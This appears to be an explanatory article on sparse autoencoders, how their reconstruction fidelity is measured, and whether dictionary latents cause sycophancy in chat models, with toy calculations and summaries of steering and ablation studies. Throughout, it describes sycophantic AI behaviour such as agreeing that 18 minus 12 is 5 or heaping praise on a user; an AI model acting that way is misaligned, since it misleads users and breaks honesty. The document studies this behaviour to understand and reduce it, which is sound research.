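# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction fidelity and the search for features that cause sycophancy

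## Sparse autoencoders and how a feature is tested for causing a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a piece of code, or flattery. If so, the sum roughly lists what the model represents at that moment, and an engineer can try turning down an unwanted direction.

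Sycophancy, the habit chat models have of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, is an obvious candidate for this kind of test. The result is hard to interpret when editing a direction that looks right changes the model's answers very little. The autoencoder's features never sum exactly to the model's original internal state, so the search may have missed the direction that causes sycophancy. There may also be no single direction that causes it.

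### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each one a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

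Much interpretability research assumes that a model represents a property as a direction in the space of activations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes between directions that can be used to read a property, called probes, and directions that can be used to change the model's behaviour, called steering vectors. Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". Taking the dot product of a probe with the activation and comparing the result with a threshold lets us predict whether the subject is plural. Adding a steering vector to the activation makes the model more likely to continue with "are" than with "is". A direction that works for one purpose need not work for the other, but some work for both. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several chat models in which a single direction both predicts whether the model will refuse a request and, when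 added or subtracted, switches refusal on or off.

Models also seem to represent far more properties than their activations have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and found that they could store more features than dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. Levine's illustration puts five features in a plane, pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their two directions, and measuring it along the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31, the cosine of 72°, is interference from the second feature. A network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are present at once.

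The number of unit vectors that can fit in $n$ dimensions with all pairwise dot products below some small $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially with $n$, at least as fast as $e^{k\varepsilon^2 n}$ for some constant $k$. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalises from toy networks to real ones.

Researchers have to infer both the feature directions and the features' strengths from recorded activations alone, a problem called dictionary learning. If the directions were already known, finding the active features would be a problem with a known solution. With $m$ features of which only $s$ are active, and directions drawn at random, roughly $s\log(m/s)$ dimensions are enough to recover the active features exactly.

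### The autoencoder

An SAE is one attempt at it. The version below follows Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes one number for each unit $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned bias, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting list of numbers is the sparse code, since nearly all of them are zero; in the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 were non-zero on an average token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

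$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the learned direction belonging to unit $i$ and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions or using them strongly. A larger $\lambda$ leads the SAE to use fewer directions, or use them less strongly, but makes the reconstruction worse. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is needed because without it the SAE could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, with no change to the reconstruction.

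This penalty is known to cause shrinkage, where the code systematically understates the strength of active units. Other designs change the rule for sparsity. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest values. The JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, leave a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and set it to zero otherwise. The JumpReLU loss, as written in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), penalises the number of active units instead of their total strength.

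A latent is one unit of the SAE, with a value $f_i(x)$ and a direction $d_i$. The dictionary is the full set of these directions. Many papers call latents "features", but it is useful to reserve "feature" for a property that the model itself represents, because whether a given latent matches any such property is usually in dispute.

A latent's encoder weights detect a signal, and its decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. These roles are much like those of Levine's probe and steering vector. Jørgensen and Hansen take the decoder direction as the better estimate of what the latent represents, because a good detector can also pick up things other than the signal of interest.

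Neither term of the loss measures how the model uses the activation afterwards. A latent enters the dictionary because it reduces squared error while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Some theorems guarantee that dictionary learning has a unique solution, up to the order and scale of the directions, but they require exactly sparse codes whose active sets are well spread. Levine points out that real activations break these conditions because features occur together. The directions an SAE finds may therefore be the model's own features, or they may be a convenient set of coordinates for describing the model's activations.

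### What the dictionary leaves over

Call the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Then, by definition,

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

or, in words, activation = reconstruction + error. A toy case shows how much can hide in the second term. Let activations have three dimensions, and let the dictionary hold four directions that all lie flat in the first two: $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, $d_3 = (0.6, -0.8, 0)$ and $d_4 = (-0.8, -0.6, 0)$. Use the same vectors as encoder weights, set every encoder bias to −0.5, and set the constant $c$ to zero.

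For the activation $x = (4, 3, 1)$, the first latent is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the second is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The other two are negative before the ReLU, which sets them to zero. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (3.5, 2.5, 0)$ and the error is $e = (0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The two errors of 0.5 come from shrinkage, while the error of 1 occurs because the dictionary has no direction that can represent it.

A reconstruction can have a small error and still miss the whole cause of a behaviour. Here the error, measured by squared length, is 1.5 out of 26, or under 6 per cent. If a later layer of this toy model uses only the third number, and a larger third number makes the model defer more to the user, then the whole cause of the deference is in that error.

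### Firing with a behaviour and causing it

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, which gives evidence of correlation, not causation. Levine compares this to seeing smoke, which makes fire more likely, although switching on a smoke machine does not start a fire. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own examples and note that a latent could respond reliably to something without having any function.

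Templeton and colleagues also give an example, which they describe as somewhat cherry-picked, in which a latent's activity is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. The prompt asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which is Sacramento. Switching off active latents one at a time shows which of them the answer depends on. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activity, and the latent for California ranked 97th. The ratio should not be taken as typical, but the example shows that ranking latents by activity can miss the ones that matter.

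There are several ways a latent can track a behaviour without causing it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the most extreme case, in which a direction can perfectly distinguish two prompts, yet moving the activation along it changes nothing because every matrix later applied to the activation maps that direction to zero.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that when a complicated behaviour regularly comes with a simple cue, such as the word "wait" in a reasoning trace, the sparsity penalty favours representing the cue with one strong latent and spreading the rest of the behaviour over many weak ones. A search for latents that separate reasoning from other text then finds the cue. The argument assumes a dictionary that could represent the behaviour perfectly, so better reconstruction alone would not remove the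 problem.

Matching an SAE latent to a known feature does not establish that the latent causes a behaviour. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audits SAEs in a setting where the true features are known, and in one configuration the matched latents pointed at the right features with a precision of 1.00. The effect of changing those latents has to be measured separately. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, likewise warn that latents with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects.

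The same caution applies to sycophancy. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selects latents in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models by their sycophancy-related descriptions and tracks how strongly each one fires as the model reasons towards an answer. These measurements cannot by themselves show that the answer would have been different had the latents stayed at zero.

### Ablation, steering, sufficiency and necessity

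Testing whether a feature causes a behaviour requires intervening on the feature. Ablation means removing a component and measuring how the behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets the component to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) find mean ablation slightly more principled for activations in general, because zero has no special meaning for them. Zero is a more natural choice for a sparse autoencoder latent, since most latents are at zero most of the time.

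Steering changes a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. With an SAE, the researcher clamps a latent to a high or negative value. Without an SAE, the researcher can add a vector $v$ to the activation $x$ with strength $\alpha$, giving $x + \alpha v$. A common choice for $v$ is the difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation over examples that show the behaviour minus the average over examples that do not. This method needs labelled examples but no SAE, so it is a natural baseline for judging SAE results.

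These tools test for two properties. A component is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. In a circuit that produces an output only when components A and B are both present, removing either one stops the output, so each is necessary, but inserting A alone does nothing. In a circuit where either component is enough, inserting either one produces the output, so each is sufficient, but removing A changes nothing because B is still there.

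Real models contain arrangements of the second kind. Some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) stay inactive until another head stops working, then replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Ablating part of such a model therefore understates how much that part contributed.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ran both tests for sycophancy on directions they extracted without an SAE. They gave a Gemma 2 model system prompts that each induce one of three styles of sycophancy (warm, ingratiating or conflict-avoiding). To test sufficiency, they ran a neutral prompt, added the style's average shift in activation along a few leading directions, and measured how much of the full behavioural change this reproduced. To test necessity, they ran the sycophantic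 prompt, projected out the same directions, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They scaled this second measure so that removing random directions scores 0 and wiping the whole layer scores 1. Insertion reproduced most of the behavioural change for two of the three styles, but removal had very little effect for any of them.

When researchers report that a latent or direction "controls" sycophancy, readers need to check which test it passed. A large effect from steering does not show that the model uses that direction without steering. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp latents beyond any value seen in the training data to get interesting results.

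### Two ways of editing

After changing a latent, a researcher must also choose how to handle the reconstruction error. The model can continue from the decoder's edited reconstruction alone, which drops the error, or from the edited reconstruction with the error added back.

In the toy example, ablating the second latent gives these results:

| What the later layers receive | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
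|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | (3.5, 2.5, 0) | (3.5, 0, 0) | (0, −2.5, 0) |
| Reconstruction plus error | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 0.5, 1) | (0, −2.5, 0) |

The change is the same in both rows, provided that the comparison stays within a row. Hoang and colleagues use the first method and compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. Comparing it with the original activation would mix the effect of removing the latent with the effect of discarding the reconstruction error. In the toy model, the third number drops from 1 to 0 when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, so the model stops deferring before any latent is removed. A comparison with the original activation would wrongly attribute that change to the second latent.

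Templeton and colleagues use the second method, and Jørgensen and Hansen follow them. Its advantage is that the model runs on its true activation except for the edit. Clamping latent $i$ to a value $\alpha$ and restoring the error gives

$$\hat{x}_{\text{edited}} + e = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

which is ordinary steering along the decoder direction, by an amount that depends on how active the latent already was. The price is that everything in the error survives. In the toy model one could set all four latents to zero and the third number would still be 1. Shrinkage leaves a residue too: after the ablation, 0.5 of the original 3 remains along the second direction.

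The two methods can also give different effect sizes. Later layers are not linear, so the same change can have a larger effect from one starting point than from another.

### What counts as sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) illustrate the basic case of sycophancy with a user who writes, "I believe 18-12 = 5. What do you think 18-12 is?" A sycophantic model calls the user brilliant and answers 5.

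That reply contains two behaviours. The first is agreement with a user's false claim. To rule out ignorance, Vennemeyer and colleagues count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user has not offered a view. The control is genuine agreement, which looks the same in the text except that the user's claim is true. The second behaviour is flattery, or sycophantic praise, which can accompany a right answer as well as a wrong one.

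A third kind of sycophancy is agreement with an opinion. For example, a user says they support a certain tax and asks what the model thinks of it. This question has no correct answer, so the evidence has to come from comparison, for instance from whether the model's view flips when the user claims the opposite position. The labels in the literature can be confusing, because agreement with false factual claims is often called "opinion sycophancy", as Vennemeyer and colleagues note.

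Different kinds of sycophancy may not share a mechanism, so an experiment on one kind may not apply to another. By steering with difference-of-means directions, Vennemeyer and colleagues could raise either false agreement or praise with little effect on the other. The best-known sycophancy latent, from the 1-million-latent dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, is a latent for praise. The texts that activate it most are lines of dialogue in which someone grovels to an emperor or an evil master. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum activation, Claude heaped praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". This shows that the latent is sufficient to cause flattery at an artificial strength, but it is little evidence about whether ablating the same latent would stop the model from agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5.

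### The puzzle

Suppose a latent fires reliably when a model caves in to a false claim, but ablating it barely reduces how often the model caves in. The SAE's dictionary doesn't capture the whole activation, and a good overall score can hide large errors. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how an SAE can explain 99.96 per cent of the variance and still miss a third of that outside a single dominant direction.

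The edit may have failed for three possible reasons. The feature that causes the behaviour may lie in the reconstruction error, where editing latents cannot affect it. The behaviour may instead depend on many features, so that the others still produce it after a few are removed. Or the researcher may have chosen the wrong latents or edited them badly.

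## How reconstruction fidelity is measured and what it leaves out

A large reconstruction error makes it more plausible that the cause of sycophancy lies in that error. Researchers measure the error either by comparing the reconstruction with the original activation, or by putting the reconstruction into the model in place of the activation and measuring how much the output changes. The two results can differ a great deal.

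### Comparing activations

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Delisle and Tan write as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many tokens. The numerator is the average squared length of the error. The denominator is what that average would be if every reconstruction were $\bar{x}$. The fraction of variance explained (FVE), which some papers call explained variance or $R^2$, is one minus the FVU. An SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly has an FVE of 1. An SAE that does only as well as guessing the average has an FVE of 0, and a worse one has a negative FVE.

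Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors:

$$\cos(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert \hat{x} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the toy activation (4, 3, 1) and its reconstruction (3.5, 2.5, 0) is 0.98. Halving every reconstruction would leave the cosine unchanged, so it cannot be used to detect an SAE that shrinks everything by the same factor.

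### Comparing outputs

A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction usually raises this loss, and researchers call the increase delta loss. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses delta loss as the main measure for its SAEs.

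Many papers rescale the rise into a score called loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the whole activation is zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction costs nothing. A score of 0 means that it is no better than deleting the activation, and a negative score means that it is worse.

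High loss-recovered scores are easy to get because zeroing the residual stream greatly increases the loss, which makes the denominator (the loss after zeroing minus the clean loss) very large. If the clean loss is 2.0, the loss after zeroing is 12.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5, then loss recovered is 95 per cent, even though the reconstruction raises the model's loss by a quarter.

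Both versions also depend only on the probability of the token that came next. To compare whole outputs, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the patched probabilities $Q$:

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose the next word in the text is "well", and both the original and the patched model give it a probability of 0.4. The original gives 0.5 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", while the patched model gives 0.1 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no". The loss is identical, so loss recovered is perfect. But the KL divergence is 0.64, and the more likely answer has changed from "yes" to "no", which matters when a user has just asked whether they are right.

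### What moves the figure

An FVE depends on choices unrelated to the quality of the dictionary, such as whether the denominator is the variance of the activations or their average squared length. The average squared length equals the variance plus the squared length of the average activation, $\bar{x}$. Suppose the variance is 10, the squared length of $\bar{x}$ is 90 and the average squared error is 3. The centred FVE, which uses the variance, is then 70 per cent, but using the average squared length gives 97 per cent for the same SAE.

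The numerator also varies. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) defines FVU as $\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x}) / \mathrm{Var}(x)$. The variance excludes the mean error, so adding the same vector to every reconstruction would not change the FVU, even if it changed the model's answers.

A few very large dimensions can matter even more. Many models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a handful of dimensions at a few token positions. As a result, most of the variance can lie along one direction, the first principal component. Let $w$ be that direction's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan split the score accordingly:

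$$\mathrm{FVU} = w \cdot \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w)\cdot \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero and the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $\mathrm{FVU}/(1-w)$. In GPT-2, where $w$ is 0.97, the SAEs explain 99.6 per cent of the total variance but miss about 14 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents missed between 12 and 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction.

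The dominant direction's share can depend on which tokens are included. In Llama 3.1 8B, the massive activations occur mainly at the first position of a text, and excluding that position cuts the share from 97 to 3 per cent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same exclusion leaves the share at 99.7 per cent, so skipping the first token does not solve the problem in every model.

Reconstruction error depends on a token's position in the text. Lieberum and colleagues exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. Among the remaining tokens, they find that the error of a residual-stream SAE is close to zero at the very beginning, climbs steeply over the first few tokens, then rises more slowly before levelling off. An evaluation on short snippets would therefore show lower error than one on long documents. A sycophantic answer usually begins after a chat template and a user's whole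 message, so the error there may be larger than a short-text average suggests.

### What published dictionaries achieve

The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. In the largest, about 65 per cent of the 34 million latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

Newer open collections cover many more models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including some SAEs fine-tuned on chat transcripts. Alibaba's Qwen3 models now have two collections. One is Qwen-Scope, and the other comes from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose SAEs were trained directly on the chat versions. He and colleagues report a substantial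 FVE at almost every layer and site. The main exception is the attention output of layer 2, which their larger dictionary reconstructs relatively badly.

Some of the most useful fidelity measurements come from papers that did not train these SAEs but checked them before using them. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) measured a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.12 on one public SAE and 0.35 on another. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports reconstruction errors of about 14 per cent for Gemma Scope 2 and 34 per cent for Qwen-Scope.

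| Dictionary | Latents | Where it was applied | Variance explained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs (2024) | 1, 4 and 34 million | Middle layer | At least 65% | Templeton and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 16,384 | Gemma 3 1B, after layer 13 | 88% | *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 16,384 | Gemma 3 4B and 12B, chat versions | About 86% | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* |
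| Qwen-Scope | 65,536 | Qwen3 8B, layer 31 | About 66% | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* |
| EleutherAI SAE | 131,072 | Llama 3.2 1B, feed-forward output of layer 8 | 65% | *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* |

These figures can't be used to rank the dictionaries because the models, layers and numbers of active latents all differ. The Gemma figures come from the narrowest dictionaries in the collection. Google's notes for one set of these SAEs, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommend four or sixteen times as many latents, and Lieberum and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same sparsity. However, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU of Gemma Scope 2 is about 2.1 times higher when the dominant direction is left out. If that ratio held for the SAE on Gemma 3 1B, its FVE would fall from 88 to about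 75 per cent.

Every dictionary in the table explains well over half of the variance, so the claim that SAEs in general explain only a small share is wrong. A failed intervention on one of these dictionaries can't be explained by the SAE missing most of the activation.

A high reconstruction score is weak evidence of a good dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often reconstruct the activations of randomly initialised models about as well as those of trained models. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can also appear to have converged while the directions in separately trained dictionaries still match little better than chance.

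### When the share falls

Reconstruction fails most clearly when an SAE is applied at a different place in the model from where it was trained. The Llama SAE in the table has an FVU of 0.35 on the feed-forward output it was trained on, but 1.08 on the residual stream, which is worse than predicting the average every time. The Gemma SAE's FVU rises less, from 0.12 on the residual stream after layer 13 to 0.21 on the residual stream entering that layer.

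SAE reconstructions are also less faithful on unfamiliar text. Lieberum and colleagues tested the Gemma Scope SAEs on different parts of the Pile, a large text collection. Delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual set of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect the Europarl result is due to the mostly English training data.

For sycophancy, the mismatch between base models and chat models matters more. Many public SAEs were trained on a base model, which only continues text, while sycophancy is mainly a problem of the chat model that developers make from it. Lieberum and colleagues applied both kinds of SAE to answers written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base-model SAEs raised the loss by almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but they did less well on FVU. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that this is because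 chat training adds some new features that hardly affect next-token prediction. A base-model SAE would miss those features, with little effect on the loss.

If they are right, sycophancy could plausibly be part of what goes missing, and checking loss alone is not very reassuring. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for instance, applied base-model SAEs to the same chat model and found high loss recovered both on Wikipedia text and on a mixture that included chat logs.

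Training an SAE on fewer tokens makes it measurably worse, but how much worse depends on the metric. An informal research log from 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, trained an SAE with 8 active latents on Pythia 70M, a very small open model. Going from 10 million to 50 million training tokens raised the FVE from 81 to 86 per cent. The share of latents that ever fired rose from 13 to 44 per cent, and the increase in loss from using the reconstruction fell from 66 to 33 per cent. On the much larger Qwen3 8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a loss recovered of 0.984 after 5 million tokens and 0.989 after 500 million. The difference is small partly because the score has a very large denominator.

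Very low L0, the average number of latents active on a token, has a similar effect. With 8, 16, 32 and 64 active latents, SAEs on the middle layer of Pythia 70M explained 81, 86, 89 and 92 per cent of the variance. The sparsest of these, which had a tiny training budget, raised the model's loss by more than 60 per cent, so its variance score was a poor guide to the damage.

### Why variance and causal weight differ

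Let $m$ be some number that describes the model's answer, such as its score for "agree" minus its score for "disagree". Let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation, which gives the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation moves in each direction. Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x} = x - e$ then changes the answer by approximately

$$m(\hat{x}) - m(x) \approx -\,g \cdot e$$

To this approximation, only the component of the error along $g$ has an effect, however large the rest of the error is, and even a small error along $g$ can reverse the answer. Neither FVU nor the training loss depends on $g$.

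In an invented example, the activations have a total variance of 200. Along one direction, $u$, the coordinate $s$ is +1 when the model is inclined to defer and −1 when it is not. The two values are equally common, so the variance along $u$ is 1, or 0.5 per cent of the total. Suppose that the score difference $m$ equals $3s$ and that nothing else affects the answer. Converting $m$ to a probability with the logistic function, the model agrees with the user 95 per cent of the time when $s$ is +1 and 5 per cent of the time when $s$ is −1.

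The table gives the chance of agreement when $s$ is +1 for two dictionaries. The first rebuilds 180 of the 200 units of variance but nothing along $u$, and the second rebuilds only 60 units, including the one along $u$.

| | FVE of 90%, without $u$ | FVE of 30%, with $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 95% | 95% |
| Reconstruction only | 50% | 95% |
| All latents ablated, error added back | 95% | 50% |

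With the first dictionary, as in the earlier toy model, the cause of the deference stays in the reconstruction error whichever features the researcher ablates. Ablation with the second dictionary removes the deference, even though that dictionary misses 70 per cent of the variance. The training objective strongly favours the first dictionary, because adding $u$ to a dictionary lowers the squared error by at most 0.5 per cent of the variance.

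Measuring loss might not catch the problem either. Suppose the later layers use $s$ only at the token where an answer begins, which is one token in 1,000. Losing $u$ raises the loss on such a token by about 0.64 when the model had correctly predicted agreement, but raises the average loss by only 0.0006. Delta loss reflects damage on typical text better than FVE does, but both are poor measures of damage to a rare behaviour.

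Real SAEs show a milder form of the same gap between variance and effect. He et al. trained SAEs with 80 and with 160 active latents, and found that those with 160 had nearly the same FVE but generally a lower delta loss. The extra latents carried little variance, but the model's predictions depended on them. Lieberum et al. and later McDougall et al. found that SAEs on the residual stream had a higher delta loss than SAEs on the attention or feed-forward outputs, with roughly the same FVU. This is probably because every later layer reads from the residual stream, while a single component's output is only a small part of it.

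Some evidence suggests that the error can be fairly harmless. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compared its SAE's error on each token with the gradient of the prediction and found an average absolute cosine of 0.0103, below the level expected by chance. This is a modest result, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are already nearly at right angles (in 4,096 dimensions, their average absolute cosine is about 0.012). It also concerns general prediction, and the gradient for deferring to a user may point in a different direction.

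### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors affect a model's output differently from random errors of the same size. Using SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, he measured the distance between each activation and its reconstruction. He then replaced the activation with either the reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. If only the size of the error mattered, both replacements would change the output equally.

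Averaged over 2 million tokens, the reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors building up over a text did not explain it either, since the ratio stayed above 2 when only one token's activation was replaced. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The effect also varied widely between individual reconstructions, with many doing no unusual harm and others doing a great deal.

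Gurnee called these errors pathological and suggested that the SAEs were systematically leaving out something important. He acknowledged a weakness in his comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, whereas his random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Most of them therefore pointed in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model may be less sensitive there.

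Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the original result and then tried two fairer baselines. In these, the random error points along the difference between either two real activations from elsewhere in the text or two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Both kinds of error disturbed the output far more than Gurnee's random error did, and generally about as much as the SAE's own error. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs of every sparsity they tried, but the comparison varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why.

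After this correction, Gurnee's ratios are weak evidence that SAEs drop unusually important features. The errors still do about as much damage as a typical shift of the same size between real activations. They are also partly systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable from the activation.

Lee and Heimersheim also studied end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities as well as the activation. These SAEs generally have a large squared error and a small KL divergence, much like the 30 per cent dictionary in the invented example. But their individual latents did not affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs.

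### An informal result from the Pythia models

To test whether FVE becomes more misleading as models grow, the research log on Pythia compares SAEs trained on 10 million tokens each at matching depths in Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M. In the middle layer, with 8 active latents, FVE was 81 per cent on the smaller model and 96 per cent on the larger one. However, the loss with the reconstruction in place was 66 per cent above normal on the smaller model and 77 per cent above normal on the larger one. In that layer, the larger model had a higher FVE but a larger increase in loss at all six sparsity levels, from 8 to 256 active latents. This pattern did not hold consistently at other depths.

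FVE was higher in the large model because variance increased more than error did. The average squared error nearly quadrupled, from 44 in the small model to 161 in the large one, while the variance grew about 18 times, from 227 to 4,131. Measures that compare each activation with its own reconstruction did not improve. In a second run, cosine similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.81 and the relative length of the error rose from 0.51 to 0.57.

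This looks like the effect that Delisle and Tan describe. The log's measurements imply that roughly 92 per cent of the variance in the larger model's middle layer lies along one direction. If the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the 4 per cent of variance it leaves unexplained is about half of the variance in all the other directions.

The claim about behaviour is much less certain than the arithmetic. The log describes a personal project with one training run per condition, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap at 8 active latents. Its scores also measure loss relative to the model's normal loss, so they can't be compared with the usual loss-recovered scores.

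Most importantly, the larger SAEs may have had too little training. When the author retrained the SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, the loss increase fell from 27 to 10 per cent for the small model and from 29 to 8 per cent for the large one, so the large model now had the smaller increase. The log has no similar rerun for the large model at 8 active latents, where the original gap was widest.

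## Attempts to change sycophancy through dictionary features

Researchers have tried to change sycophancy by clamping latents, setting them to zero, removing directions built from their encoder weights, and using latents to choose which of a model's weights to retrain. Most attempts changed the behaviour to some degree, but they are hard to compare because the studies measure different kinds of sycophancy and rarely report an FVE with their results.

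### Early steering experiments

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues made Claude 3 Sonnet respond with effusive praise by clamping the praise latent in a dictionary that may have explained only about 65 per cent of the variance. The edit still worked because it pushes along a single decoder direction and doesn't depend on what else the dictionary captures. Successful steering therefore shows that the dictionary contains one useful direction, but not that it contains the others that matter.

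*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post, starts with a steering vector that already works in Microsoft's Phi-3 and looks for a few latents whose decoder directions add up to it. For refusal, two latents were enough to rebuild a vector that worked about as well as the original and sometimes better. One of the two seems to fire mostly on apologies. The post gives reasons to doubt these results, which got worse with either more or fewer latents and rest on 100 samples and a single safety model.

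A refusal result doesn't carry over to sycophancy, but the method is directly relevant to the missing-feature explanation. If a few latents can rebuild a vector that controls sycophancy, then the dictionary contains directions that control it. A failure to rebuild the vector would be harder to interpret. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Mayne and colleagues that steering vectors lie outside the range of inputs SAEs are designed for. For instance, a difference-of-means vector can have a negative component along a latent's direction, which an SAE can't represent because its latents are never negative.

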